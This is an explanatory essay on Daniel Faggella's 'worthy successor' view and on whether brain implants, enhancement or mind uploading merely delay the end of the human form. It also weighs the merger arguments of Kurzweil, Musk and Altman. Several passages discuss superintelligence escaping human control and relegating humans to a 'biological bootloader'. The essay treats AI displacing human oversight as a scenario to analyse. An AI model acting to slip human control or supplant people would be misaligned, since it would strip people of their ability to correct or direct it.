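# Daniel Faggella on brain-computer interfaces, cognitive enhancement and mind uploading

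## Faggella's early transhumanism and the three technologies

Daniel Faggella is an American writer, market researcher and podcast host who argues that humanity should aim to create a posthuman intelligence worth handing the future to. He thinks brain implants, cognitive enhancement and mind uploading may take people part of the way there, but that they only delay the end of the human form.

Faggella came to the subject from psychology. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Daniel G. Faggella, M.A.*, he earned a master's degree in positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, from the University of Pennsylvania in 2011, with a thesis on how people acquire skills. In 2012 he founded TechEmergence, later renamed Emerj, a market-research and publishing firm that studies the returns companies get from AI. He was its chief executive from 2018 to 2025 and still advises it.

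He also did more speculative work alongside the business. He ran a website called Sentient Potential, which the foundation's older profile, *Daniel G. Faggella, MA*, describes as a set of expert interviews on how best to move beyond present human potential. Robohub's *Daniel Faggella* also lists a book he wrote, *Explorations into the Philosophy of Transhumanism*, with a subtitle about viewing the future "through the thinkers of the past". In April 2024 he started The Trajectory, a podcast and newsletter about the politics of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks) and about what should come after humans. He uses the term "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence fit to take over.

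Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits. The name refers to humanism, and the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology lists among humanism's central tenets the claims that humans have no fixed destiny and are free to make their own history. Transhumanists extend that freedom to the body and the brain. A posthuman is a being so changed from humans, or so unlike them from the start, that it does not count as human. Ross (2019) reports in *Transhumanism* that transhumanists use the word "transhuman" for someone in transition to the posthuman. Ross adds that people already drink coffee, replace worn-out joints and rely on smartphones, and that some commentators consider this enough to make them transhuman.

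Under the definition of "posthuman", a posthuman could be a person who has uploaded their mind or an AGI that engineers built from scratch and that was never human. Much of the disagreement about Faggella's position is about how much that difference matters.

### Brain-computer interfaces

Freeman explains in *Brain–computer interfaces* that a brain-computer interface (BCI) combines hardware that records brain signals, most often the electrical signals of neurons, with software that finds features in those signals and converts them into commands. Some devices also stimulate the brain.

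Speech decoding illustrates the steps. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the strip of cortex that moves the lips, tongue and larynx. The user then tries to say sentences that appear on a screen, while a machine-learning program learns which patterns of activity go with which speech sounds. Once the program has learned enough, the user can attempt any sentence. The program estimates the sounds, a language model picks the most likely words, and a computer displays them or reads them aloud. The device mainly decodes attempted movement rather than thought in general.

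Two teams published large gains in 2023. At Stanford, Francis Willett and colleagues used 128 electrodes to let a woman with motor neuron disease communicate at 62 words per minute, with about one word in four wrong on a vocabulary of 125,000 words. In San Francisco, Sean Metzger and colleagues laid 253 electrodes on the surface of another woman's brain and reached 78 words per minute with a smaller vocabulary. The following year, a team at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes and cut the error rate to about 2.5 percent, but at roughly 32 words per minute.

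Very few people have such implants. One review counted 67 trial participants up to the end of 2023. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded with the long-run aim of merging people with AI, first implanted its 1,024-electrode device in a human in January 2024. It reported 12 users by September 2025 and 21 trial participants by January 2026. As of June 2025, no interface had approval for use outside clinical trials, according to *Brain-computer interfaces* (Works in Progress, 2025). Researchers, users and founders expected the first American approvals within five years.

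All of this work aims to restore lost abilities. A device that manages 78 words per minute is life-changing for someone who cannot speak, but ordinary conversation runs at around 150, so the device is useless to someone who can. The researchers also describe their aims in medical terms. Cavuoto and Koff (2025) report in *NBR Editors Interview BCI Researchers at Neuroscience 2025* that the BCI panel at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2025 discussed restoring touch, speech and movement to paralyzed people. Even *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay on MIT's computing site, concentrates on patients who cannot speak, cannot move, or have disorders that resist other treatment, though it expects neural interfaces to be among the most transformative uses of AI within a decade.

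Putting information into the brain is harder than getting it out. The best results so far are modest and involve physical sensation. A group at the University of Pittsburgh stimulated the touch area of a paralyzed man's cortex while he controlled a robotic arm, and the crude sense of contact cut his typical time on a grasping task from about 21 seconds to about 10. That is a real achievement, but merging minds with AI would require something closer to writing ideas into the brain, and nobody has shown how to do that.

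### Cognitive enhancement

Cognitive enhancement means raising a healthy person's mental abilities with drugs, genes, implants or software. Drugs have the longest record, and it is poor. According to Scientific American's *The Runaway Train of Cognitive Enhancement*, 30 percent of Americans took a "smart drug" supplement at least once in 2017, although studies had repeatedly found a negligible effect on intellect. Prescription stimulants do slightly better. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled the trials in healthy adults and found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved mental performance by about a fifth of a standard deviation, modafinil by less, and d-amphetamine not at all.

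Genetic enhancement currently means choosing among embryos, so it could only help the next generation. Thousands of gene variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, and parents can only choose from the embryos they have. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score for intelligence would add about 2.5 IQ points on average.

Implants offer the most suggestive result. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded how neurons in the hippocampus, a region essential to memory, fired during successful recall, then played those patterns back through the same electrodes. Recall improved by about 35 percent. The volunteers were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, and many had impaired memory, so it is unclear whether a healthy brain would benefit.

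The Geneva foundation GESDA is more optimistic. Its *Cognitive Enhancement* presents the field as accelerating rapidly, helped by AI models that find structure in huge neural datasets. This probably does speed up the science, but it has not yet produced a drug or device that makes a healthy adult markedly more intelligent. Software is the exception, if one counts external tools.

### Mind uploading

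Mind uploading means copying or moving a person's mind into a computer by scanning and emulating the brain. In the usual proposal, technicians would preserve a brain, slice it extremely thin, image every slice with an electron microscope, trace each neuron and its connections, work out how each cell responds to its inputs, and run the network as a program. The economist Robin Hanson calls the result an "em". In his answer to Emerj's survey *How Will We Reach the Singularity?*, he defines it as a cell-by-cell model with the same input-output behavior as a particular human brain. The scan would destroy the original brain, so people disagree about whether the em would be the same person or only a copy.

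Brain scanning has advanced considerably. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* by 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project released a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly, and more than a million times the volume of the mouse sample. A Harvard and Google team needed 1.4 petabytes to store data for one cubic millimeter of human cortex. At that rate, a whole brain would need well over a million petabytes.

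Emulation lags behind scanning because a wiring diagram leaves out most of what the cells do. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly map into a running model in 2024. They gave every neuron the same simple equation and set the strength of each link by counting connections. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons drive feeding. That result is impressive for so crude a model, but the model has no hormones or learning, and it reproduces particular circuits rather than all of a fly's behavior. Four decades after the worm map, still no emulation captures that animal's full behavior. Faster AI research could speed up progress toward a human emulation, but current models are very far from one.

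### What Faggella wrote before the worthy successor essay

In 2013 all three technologies were much more primitive, and Faggella was interested in whether people would accept them. *Why Augmentation Isn’t So “Far Out”* (2013), published on May 7, argues that people adopt a technology when it gets them something they think they want, however strange it looked beforehand. Faggella himself had been certain that nobody would want email in their pocket. He expected Google Glass, then a new computer built into a pair of spectacles, to succeed or fail on the same test, and thought that if it failed, another company would probably succeed.

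He thought implants would follow the same slope but would also be a different kind of change. A baby from 50,000 years ago, raised today, would grow up with essentially our faculties, so in his view no tool had yet altered what a human is. He thought memory implants, artificial senses and fully immersive simulations would, taking people "well beyond the plateau of 'human'". He expected doctors to use such devices first, to cure blindness and paralysis. Healthy people would then ask for them too, and he believed enhancement "will be inevitable".

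*Would Technological “Enhancement” Make Us More, or Less, Human?*, from August 13, 2013, adds competition to the argument. Faggella says that if one company's staff can clear their email without a keyboard, its rivals will have to follow, and that if workers in one industry take a pill that lets them sleep 30 minutes a night, other industries will too. He then addresses the fear that enhancement would make people more like appliances. He answers that people who fear this are picturing vacuum cleaners and film robots, and that an implant might as easily make someone more creative or emotionally richer. He responds to doubts that any of this is possible by citing the moon landing and the four-minute mile. This is a weak argument, since plenty of things that people once called impossible have stayed impossible.

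The claim about usefulness has held up fairly well for wearable devices. Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in 2015, but smart glasses from other companies later found a market. The step from repair to enhancement is doubtful, because an implant requires brain surgery and a healthy buyer will compare it with a phone, which requires only money and attention. Thirteen years later, the people in BCI trials are still patients. Faggella gave no date, so his prediction has not failed, but the evidence for it is still mostly analogy.

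In 2013 Faggella saw enhancement partly as a goal and partly as a stage in a longer transition. In his August essay he treats it largely as a goal. The person who gets the implant is the one who benefits, and the open question is which parts of our biology "we want to keep or surpass". In his May essay he looks further ahead. The transitions he calls plausible include human-level consciousness "with circuitry alone" and trillions of minds living inside computers, and he mentions that some experts find it ridiculous to imagine *Homo sapiens* piloting spacecraft in the year 3000. But he names no successor to humanity and warns that pointing to any one direction as the answer would be "misguided, naive and dangerous". He asks instead for a careful rollout.

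His interviews from this period focused on laboratory research. He spoke to two people from BrainGate, a research program that tests implants in paralyzed volunteers. In *The gateway to advanced neuroprosthetics*, Jessica Feldman tells him what the implants reveal about brain circuitry, and the article ends with the question of whether any area of human life would escape the technology. In *The intersection of engineering and neuroscience*, Dan Bacher expects hands-free controls to spread from disabled users to everyone, a milder version of Faggella's own slope. In September 2015, Singularity Weblog published Faggella's conversation with the philosopher Nayef Al-Rodhan about the five motives that Al-Rodhan says will drive transhumanism: power, pride, profit, pleasure and permanence.

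By the time of his TEDx talk *Tinkering with Consciousness* (2015), Faggella was putting the moral stakes first. The talk's description starts with chips that let paralyzed people answer email and electrodes that relieve severe depression. A rhetorical question follows: if nothing matters outside conscious awareness, does tinkering with consciousness itself not deserve an open-minded global conversation among many disciplines? Enhancement is still the main subject, and the talk's biography gives "the future of human potential and cognitive enhancement" as his sole focus. But an argument that places value in consciousness rather than in the human species leaves room for conscious beings that are not human to have value too. He also came to speak of a transition, as in the subtitle of his essay *Lotus Eaters vs World Eaters*, "A Fork in the Road in the Transhuman Transition".

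Emerj asked 32 researchers with doctorates, nearly all in AI, how machine intelligence would come to surpass human intelligence, an event often called the singularity. The survey is undated but was done after 2017. AGI was the most popular answer, at 43 percent. Another 19 percent, which Emerj counts as five people, chose a merger of humans and machines, and one person, Hanson, chose brain emulation. Such small numbers are weak evidence of expert opinion, and Emerj acknowledges in *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* that people who expect the singularity may have been more likely to reply.

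Helgi Páll Helgason, who expected a merger, argued that without larger mental capacity and sensory bandwidth, people could not guide or even understand events at that level of complexity. Emerj reports in *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?* that 63 percent of respondents thought humans would still have a role after the singularity, and that those who expected a merger were the most hopeful. Keith Wiley thought uploaded humans would matter as much as any AI. The AI researcher Joscha Bach disagreed, arguing that human minds could compete with optimized AI only by changing in ways that would "remove all relevant traces of humanity".

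## Why Faggella thinks merging delays the end of the human form

Faggella's present view of merging is close to the one Bach gave Emerj, but he bases it more on a claim about value than on a forecast about minds and hardware. He made that claim in his essay *A Worthy Successor – The Purpose of AGI*. Sutner and Ajao, who hosted him on TechTarget's podcast Targeting AI, quote his definition of a worthy successor as a being that exceeds the whole human race in capability, intelligence, and "ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". Dartmouth Apologia's *Transhumanism and the Human Spirit*, a Christian critique, quotes a version based on preference, in which the successor is so advanced that you would think it best if it, "rather than humanity, took the mantle of the future".

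### What Faggella values

The word "subsequently" in that definition makes moral value follow from the other items on the list. A companion essay is titled *Potentia – The Morally Worthy "Stuff"*. *Potentia* is Latin for power or capacity, and the philosopher Spinoza used it for the power by which a thing acts and keeps itself in existence. Judging from the title and the definition, Faggella probably means that what deserves to continue is the growing range of things that living beings can do, sense and think. Another of his titles, *Negative Utilitarianism Won't Take Us Where We Need to Go*, fits this reading well. Negative utilitarians put reducing suffering first, and a universe without life would fully achieve that goal.

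Faggella describes this using the image of a flame, which is what is valuable in life and mind, and a torch, which is whatever being carries it for now. In *Stewarding the Flame*, his interview series in *The Trajectory*, he explores what "flame" living things have that other things lack. The notes to an August 2026 episode include the question of how human-machine interfaces might keep humans relevant as the "torch" of the living process. He used the words more loosely when he told Sutner and Ajao that keeping "the torch of life" alive would mean a posthuman intelligence that could populate galaxies and perhaps escape into other dimensions.

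If value lies in capacities, no species has a permanent claim to carry the flame. Humans would outrank mice because they can do and understand more, and a being with far greater abilities and understanding would outrank humans for the same reason. Anyone who accepts the first ranking on those grounds has to accept the second or explain what value being human adds.

One difficulty is that greater capacity doesn't guarantee moral value. A machine might be cleverer and more durable than all of humanity and feel nothing. In 2015 Faggella suggested that nothing matters outside conscious awareness, and by that standard such a machine would be worthless however far it spread. The two positions are consistent only if a worthy successor must also be conscious, so the whole project depends on telling conscious machines from unconscious ones.

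Dartmouth Apologia has a different complaint, that Faggella uses human reasoning and human values to argue that both should become obsolete. This doesn't refute him, since parents also use their own judgment when they decide that a grown child should take over the farm. But he does need to explain how humans, using human standards, could judge whether a successor is worthy before they hand over control.

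### Where merging comes in

In the podcast's standing description, Faggella writes that AGI and "man-machine merger" are both "going to radically expand the process of life beyond humanity". He doesn't present merger as an alternative to AGI that would preserve humanity. In his notes to the episode *Joscha Bach*, he describes the subject of the series that began with the worthy successor essay as posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

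His clearest statement about implants comes from a May 2013 essay, in which he called a literal merger with computers "a genuine shift in the human condition". He told Sutner and Ajao that humanity would probably be "attenuated" not long after AGI arrives and said, "So, we would fade out." He doubted that people would have much control over this and hoped for "a nice way of bowing out". One such way may be posthuman bliss inside advanced simulations, which he and Koetsier discussed in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*.

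None of these remarks contains the whole argument that merging only delays the end of the human form. The steps below join them up.

1. **Changing the brain changes the mind.** This is Faggella's own claim. In his 2015 talk Faggella looked ahead to consciousness that is "malleable, accessible, expandable", and pointed to experiments that replace parts of mammalian brains with digital devices.
2. **Competition or desire spreads each useful change.** This is also his, from the 2013 essays on rival companies and on devices that get people what they think they want.
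3. **The same pressures then act on people who have already changed.** This is partly his. He called the slope slippery and imagined senses and cognition at "millions of times their present capacities", but he gave no reason why the pressure should never let up.
4. **The machine part can keep growing and the organic part cannot, so the organic part becomes a shrinking share of the whole.** This is a reconstruction.
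5. **Eventually what remains is not human in form.** The human form has then ended, later than if AGI had simply displaced people, and by a different route. This too is a reconstruction, though it agrees with the podcast's description.

Whether merging delays the end of the human form depends on what it is compared with. It is a delay compared with a world in which AGI arrives and people stay as they are. But if nobody would otherwise build AGI or merge with anything, merging brings the end forward, possibly by a very long time, since *Homo sapiens* has already lasted about 300,000 years. Faggella expects AGI sooner than many people do, so he has reason to compare merging with a world where AGI arrives. Even then, merging delays the end only if the interfaces are ready in time, and AGI may well come first because implants are still confined to trial patients.

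### A numerical illustration

Some invented numbers make the fourth step easier to examine. Suppose a person's biological part always does one unit of mental work, while the machine part starts at one unit and doubles every year. After t years the biological share is 1/(1 + 2^t). It starts at a half and falls to a third after one year, about 3 percent after five and roughly 0.1 percent after ten.

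Slower growth would only delay the decline. If the machine part grew by 10 percent a year, the biological share would take about 73 years to fall as low. But the share would settle at 10 percent if the machine part stopped growing at nine times the size of the biological part, and it would stay at half if genes or drugs let the biological part grow equally fast. So the argument depends on the machine part outgrowing the brain without limit, or at least for a very long time.

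A small part of a mind can still have a lot of control over it. The hypothalamus weighs about four grams, around 0.3 percent of a human brain, and it does much to govern hunger, thirst and body temperature. Much of the larger cortex's activity goes toward getting food that the hypothalamus has made the person want. The biological part of a merged mind could perhaps play a similar role, setting the aims that the machine part pursues. The comparison is imperfect because the hypothalamus and the cortex evolved together in the same bodies, so they survived or died together. The human part would also be slow, and after choosing a goal it might have no way to check the millions of decisions that the machine part made over the next few hours.

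The numbers are also a poor guide to identity. In the example, the whole original brain is still there after ten years, attached to something a thousand times larger, and that ratio alone does not make its owner a different person.

### Four meanings of "human form"

The phrase can refer to the human body, the species, a kind of mind, or a particular person who continues through time. Steps 1 to 5 work better for some of these meanings than for others.

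Uploading, as usually proposed, ends the human body at once because the scan destroys the brain. A person with implants can keep adding devices for decades and still have a body, so something else has to remove the organic part, and the usual candidate is competition. Living tissue needs food, warmth and sleep, and to stay in a competitive system it would have to contribute enough to justify that upkeep. Motors already outperform muscle, and chips run through billions of cycles a second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times. Human bodies also can't help produce more machines the way they produce more humans, and much of the industry that makes machine parts is deadly to living things. A company or state that dropped its organic components would therefore do better than one that kept them, and after enough rounds of competition no cyborgs would be left.

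This goes further than Faggella's 2013 essays, in which competition makes people add to themselves but nobody has to give up their brain. It is also less certain than it sounds. Hybrids last when each part does something the other does badly, which is why AI systems run on general-purpose processors as well as the specialized chips that do most of the arithmetic. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, which is hard to beat. And future minds might keep organic parts because they like how they feel, though that preference would protect those parts only where competition is weak enough for the minds to survive any disadvantage.

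A precedent from biology probably supports Faggella's view. More than a billion years ago, one cell took in a bacterium whose descendants became mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's usable energy. The bacterial line survived the merger because cells need it, but it lost nearly everything that had made it a bacterium. A human mitochondrion has 37 genes, while a free-living bacterium usually has thousands.

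The argument is weak when applied to the species. *Homo sapiens* will continue as long as enough people keep having children in the ordinary way, even if others merge. The Amish of North America reject much technology, and their population doubles about every 20 years. The species would end only if everyone merged, or if those who refused died out or lost the land and energy they live on. The Amish do well partly because the state protects their property. Unmerged humans would similarly depend on much more powerful neighbors, so they might survive but have little say in anything.

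The argument is strongest if "human form" means a kind of mind. Faggella's test in 2013 was that a baby from 50,000 years ago would grow up with our faculties. Someone who never forgets, chooses their own moods and has several new senses would fail it. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce describes a way to reach posthuman intelligence without machines, in which parents choose genes for clever, happy children, who grow up to design still cleverer ones, over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. Uploading could change the mind less. Robin Hanson expects the first emulations to have recognizably human personalities, since engineers would copy brains long before they understood them well enough to redesign them.

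The same test, however, casts doubt on whether merging delays the end of the human form. If perfect memory is enough to take someone off the human plateau, the human kind of mind ends with the first very powerful implant, while the machine share is still tiny. The long decline in the numerical example would then happen after the human form had already ended.

### Whether the person survives

Many people who hope to merge or upload would accept all of this and not mind, because they want to survive and don't much care whether they do so as humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts someone as posthuman if their health, cognition or emotional capacity goes far beyond the present human maximum, and he argues that some posthuman ways of being would be very good. He adds that becoming posthuman could be good for an existing person, which is possible only if that person still exists afterwards.

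Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, thinks they would be. In his 2010 essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, he argued that memories and character make someone a particular person, that the connections between neurons store these, and that an emulation with the same connections is therefore the same person. He considers both the body and the brain replaceable.

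Susan Schneider, a philosopher who studies minds and machines, disagrees. In *Artificial You* (2019), she imagines a scan that leaves the brain unharmed. The upload wakes with all your memories while you are still sitting in the chair, so she concludes that the upload is someone else. On her view, destroying your brain during the scan would have killed you without turning the upload into you. She adds that nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness, which is a problem for implants as well as uploads. If chips cannot, a person who replaced the relevant parts of the brain with them would stop being conscious. In *How transhumanism dangerously ignores human nature*, Edwards reports on a festival debate between Schneider, the transhumanist politician Zoltan Istvan and two others, and describes the movement's believers as divided.

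Gradual replacement is the standard answer to the objection that an uploaded mind is only a copy. In *how humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, a LessWrong contributor agrees that a scan would merely create a second person, and proposes an implant that gradually takes over the mind until the biological brain is no longer essential. Doctors could then sedate the brain, put the implant into a robot and ask the robot how it feels. If it reported feeling continuous with the earlier person, it could discard the old body.

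This procedure has an advantage over scanning because it never produces two complete minds that could each claim to be the original person. But the robot's report of continuity at the end is worthless as a test. An upload made by scanning would have the same memories and report the same feeling, and the forum post rejects that upload as a mere copy. If the robot's testimony counts, so does the scanned upload's. Whatever makes gradual replacement safer must lie in the process, and the robot's testimony can't confirm it.

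James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, doubts that there is a fact about whether the merged being is "really" you. He argued in 2013 that transhumanists assume a lasting self even as they propose to alter every element of consciousness, and that neuroscience gives little support to the idea of such a self. If he is right, the question is like asking whether a club is the same club after all its members and rules have changed. Schneider's worry and Hayworth's promise of survival would then both lose much of their force.

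The disagreement affects what Faggella's argument would mean for someone deciding whether to merge. If Hayworth is right, the human form may disappear while everyone who had it lives on, a loss closer to growing up than to dying. If Schneider is right, merging could kill people sooner than AGI would have. Faggella can accept either answer because he puts the value in the flame, and can count a merged being as a worthy carrier even if nobody survived the process. Most people, though, probably care most about whether they survive.

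### Whether people could stop partway

Step 3 fails if people can take the first enhancements and then agree to go no further. The philosopher Nicholas Agar recommends roughly this in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He defends moderate enhancements and opposes radical ones because he thinks radical enhancement would make people lose touch with much of what they now value.

Enough people would have to want to stop, and some enthusiasts doubt that they would. Ruth (2014), in *Human Augmentation*, writes as a committed transhumanist who longs to be faster, stronger and smarter. Ruth compares the appeal of augmentation to that of steroids and plastic surgery, where one improvement leads to the next, and is unsure whether the law should treat it like a prescription drug or ban it, but thinks it deserves the caution people give to weapons of mass destruction.

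Such rules can be hard to enforce, as doping in sport shows. Athletes have a strong reason to dope if they think their rivals do, and decades of testing have reduced doping without ending it. Heritable gene editing is a more hopeful case. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first edited babies in 2018, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Few have openly tried to follow him. But gene editing is easy to give up at present, because it offers parents little that embryo screening doesn't. A country would lose far more by banning an implant that doubled an engineer's output.

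Such a ban would also be harder to enforce. Inspectors can count the operations in which surgeons fit implants, but afterwards the machine part can grow through software updates and rented computing power, with no visible change. A limit on merging would therefore have to cover what people connect to, which in practice means limiting AI itself.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined uploads that hand over one mental function after another to more efficient modules, because those that refuse fall behind, until the economy is thriving and nobody in it is conscious. He thought that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, could reliably prevent this, since any group left outside an agreement could outcompete the groups inside it. That may be too pessimistic, because a few large powers that monitored one another might manage without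 a world authority, as they have with some weapons. In 2013 Faggella hoped that experts would work together on a "very careful, very calibrated" introduction of these technologies. He later doubted that people will have much control over how they fade out, which suggests that he has lost most of that hope.

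## Merging as a way to keep humans central

Faggella likes the idea of merging more than his conclusions suggest. When Koetsier asked whether he would upload himself or wire extra memory into his brain after AGI, he called joining a grander intelligence "a sparkling and lovely vision", but he did not think it would be "realistic or warranted". He suspected that people believe in it because they need a reason to get up in the morning. That may explain their hope, but it does not address the arguments of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who each want merging to save something different.

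### Kurzweil and the survival of the person

Kurzweil wants the person to survive. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described a future world that is "still human but that transcends our biological roots". He thinks a person is a pattern of information, because the body replaces much of its matter over the years and the person remains. On this view, machines could gradually take over the pattern.

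He envisions the merger as a link between the brain and remote computers. According to *We Are the Borg*, a skeptical book review in The American Scholar, he suggests sending billions of tiny robots through the bloodstream to place electrodes in the brain, and thinks such robots may replace the blood. The forum post *Mobile phone in our brain and merging with computers* reproduces his comment to the Guardian that the result would be like having a phone in your brain, with instant answers from the cloud.

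Kurzweil expects this to expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, so he accepts that the biological part will become tiny. He does not think that makes the result less human, because he defines humans as the species that reaches beyond its limits. He still held this view in September 2026, when he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that wants to send magnetically controlled nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. "The whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers," he said at the announcement (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Subsense is still experimenting on mice, and the headset it showed was a non-working mock-up.

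The definition is too broad to settle much. An AI that engineers built from scratch could also reach beyond limits, and Kurzweil accepted in 2005 that future machines would be human even if they were not biological. By that definition, humanity cannot lose its central place to AI, but only because "humanity" then includes AI. His claim that particular people will survive the change is more substantial, and it depends on whether a person is a pattern.

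### Musk and human relevance

Musk worries that people will stop mattering. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* opens with the tweet. Musk called this outcome increasingly probable in the rest of the tweet, which Alvy (2015) gives in *Superinteligencias futuras*.

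Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016. Linux Pro Magazine's *Bread and Relevance* reports that in Dubai the next February, he predicted "a closer merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence" and said it would need a high-bandwidth interface with the brain. He considers people cyborgs already. According to the fan site Musk Wiki's *Merging with AI*, which draws on a 2024 interview, he sees phones and laptops as a third layer of the mind, above the limbic system (which handles emotions and drives) and the cortex. Keyboards and screens make the connection to that layer slow. With a fast enough connection, he told the writer Tim Urban in 2017, AI "wouldn't be 'other'—it would be you".

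The argument for merging is that AI will become much more capable than people, and a separate AI might have aims that people could not overrule. An AI that worked as part of someone's mind would serve that person's aims, much as the cortex serves the limbic system's drives. On this view, people should join with AI before it outgrows them. Musk told Axios, in *Elon Musk*, that humans must merge with machines to overcome AI's "existential threat". In the same interview, he said Neuralink's long-term aspiration was a symbiosis with AI, open to enough people that governments and large companies could not keep superhuman intelligence to themselves.

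The claim about aims is the weakest part of the argument. A company would train the AI layer and could change it overnight, whereas a person's cortex cannot pass to a new owner. A fast link to an AI with bad aims would also give that AI fast access to the person's brain.

More bandwidth may not help much either. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in 2024 that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, talking or solving puzzles. They predicted that a brain implant would do no better than a telephone. Their estimate covers deliberate behavior, and an implant might read the many brain processes that underlie it. But nobody has shown that those processes contain wishes a machine could act on.

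The Conversation's *Merging our brains with machines won't stop the rise of the robots* also raises the possibility that the human brain could become a handicap in a contest with AI that runs on software alone. This has largely happened in chess. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an open tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers, but the best programs now gain little or nothing from a human partner. The comparison is incomplete, because chess players never have to decide what counts as winning, which might be a merged human's main job.

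### Musk in 2025 and 2026

Musk still promotes merging. In November 2025 he told Tesla's shareholders that human consciousness could live in the company's Optimus robots within 20 years, with Neuralink's help, as Alleyne (2025) reports in *Elon Musk Says Human Consciousness Could Live Inside Robots Within 20 Years*. Two months later he was planning to make more implants so that people could keep pace with superintelligence, according to Olson (2026) in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*.

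On October 5, 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reproduces the post and some of the replies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats it more cautiously, as a new version of his old warning from someone who still worries about safety. In an earlier interview, excerpted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk's*, he had already said that "we are the biological bootloader for AI" and called merging the best case. The 2026 post differed in describing the bootloader's job as a possible success.

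Later that month he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that people could not expect to control an AI vastly smarter than they are. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, summarizes his view that superintelligence would watch humans from a distance, as humans watch chimpanzees in a nature reserve. As a safeguard, he stressed training AI to seek truth and be curious, so that it would find humanity interesting enough to keep. That safeguard depends on the AI's character, and it would work equally well, or badly, for people without implants.

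In an interview with Tablet magazine on December 1, Musk refused to reduce humans to a bootloader. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为"黑猩猩部落"* (2026), he argued that civilization needs humans as a safety net because they have proved reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence has not. This fits the metaphor better than he may have intended, since a computer keeps its bootloader and needs it again after every crash, but humans kept as a backup would not control what the system does while it is running.

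### Altman and the avoidance of conflict

In *The Merge* (December 2017), Altman uses Musk's image of people as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". He guesses that people can either play that role and fade away, or work out what a successful merger looks like. He thinks superhuman AI is coming unless people destroy themselves first. He argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight, so he wants "one team" whose members all care about one another. He calls this "probably our best-case scenario". He says the merger could take almost any form, from electrodes to a close friendship with a chatbot. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that he would love to upload his brain.

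He also thinks the merger has already begun, but his examples are of technology controlling people, which weakens the case that merging would keep humans central. He writes that phones "control us", that feeds determine how people feel, and that he himself had great trouble resisting the algorithms.

Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, objects that Altman assumes the machines will want to bring people along. Engineers might be able to make an AI care about people, but then a separate AI would be safe too, and nobody would need to merge with it for protection. If they can't, connecting it to a brain is reckless. The same problem applies to Musk's argument. Merging is easier to defend as a way to keep people relevant, because a kind, separate AI could keep everyone safe and still leave them with nothing important to do.

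*Humanity's Next Leap*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, makes roughly that case. Ball finds it hard to see how people will keep their collective grasp on the world unless humans and machines merge faster. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, read Musk's October post much as Marcus did, so a person can want a merger without wanting a successor.

Altman has become calmer about merging. In a 2025 blog post he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", and he expected many people to go on living much as before while some chose to plug in. He also co-founded a brain-interface company, Merge Labs. The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race* reported that it was worth $850 million in August 2025, before it had fully launched. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a hostile blog post, dates OpenAI's lead investment in the company to January 15, 2026. Kurzweil, Musk and Altman now all have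 ties to companies that hope to sell brain interfaces, which is a reason to discount their timelines, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

On May 1, 2026, Altman tweeted that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) contrasts this with Altman's earlier remarks about uploading and about humanity designing its own descendants. The statements are compatible if the tools become part of their users, but "augment" would then include changes that most readers of the tweet probably did not have in mind.

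### Four questions for Faggella and the merger advocates

Faggella sorts people into three groups by their hopes for the future. The "preservation" group wants to build nothing that goes beyond humanity, and would ban brain interfaces as well as strong AI. The "progression" group accepts implants, enhancement and even strong AI as long as human identity and values remain at the core. The "ascension" group hopes that intelligence will rise as far above humans as humans are above amino acids. Faggella told Koetsier that he belongs to the ascension group. He would still spend a while in progression first and wants international coordination, because he doesn't think a worthy successor will come automatically.

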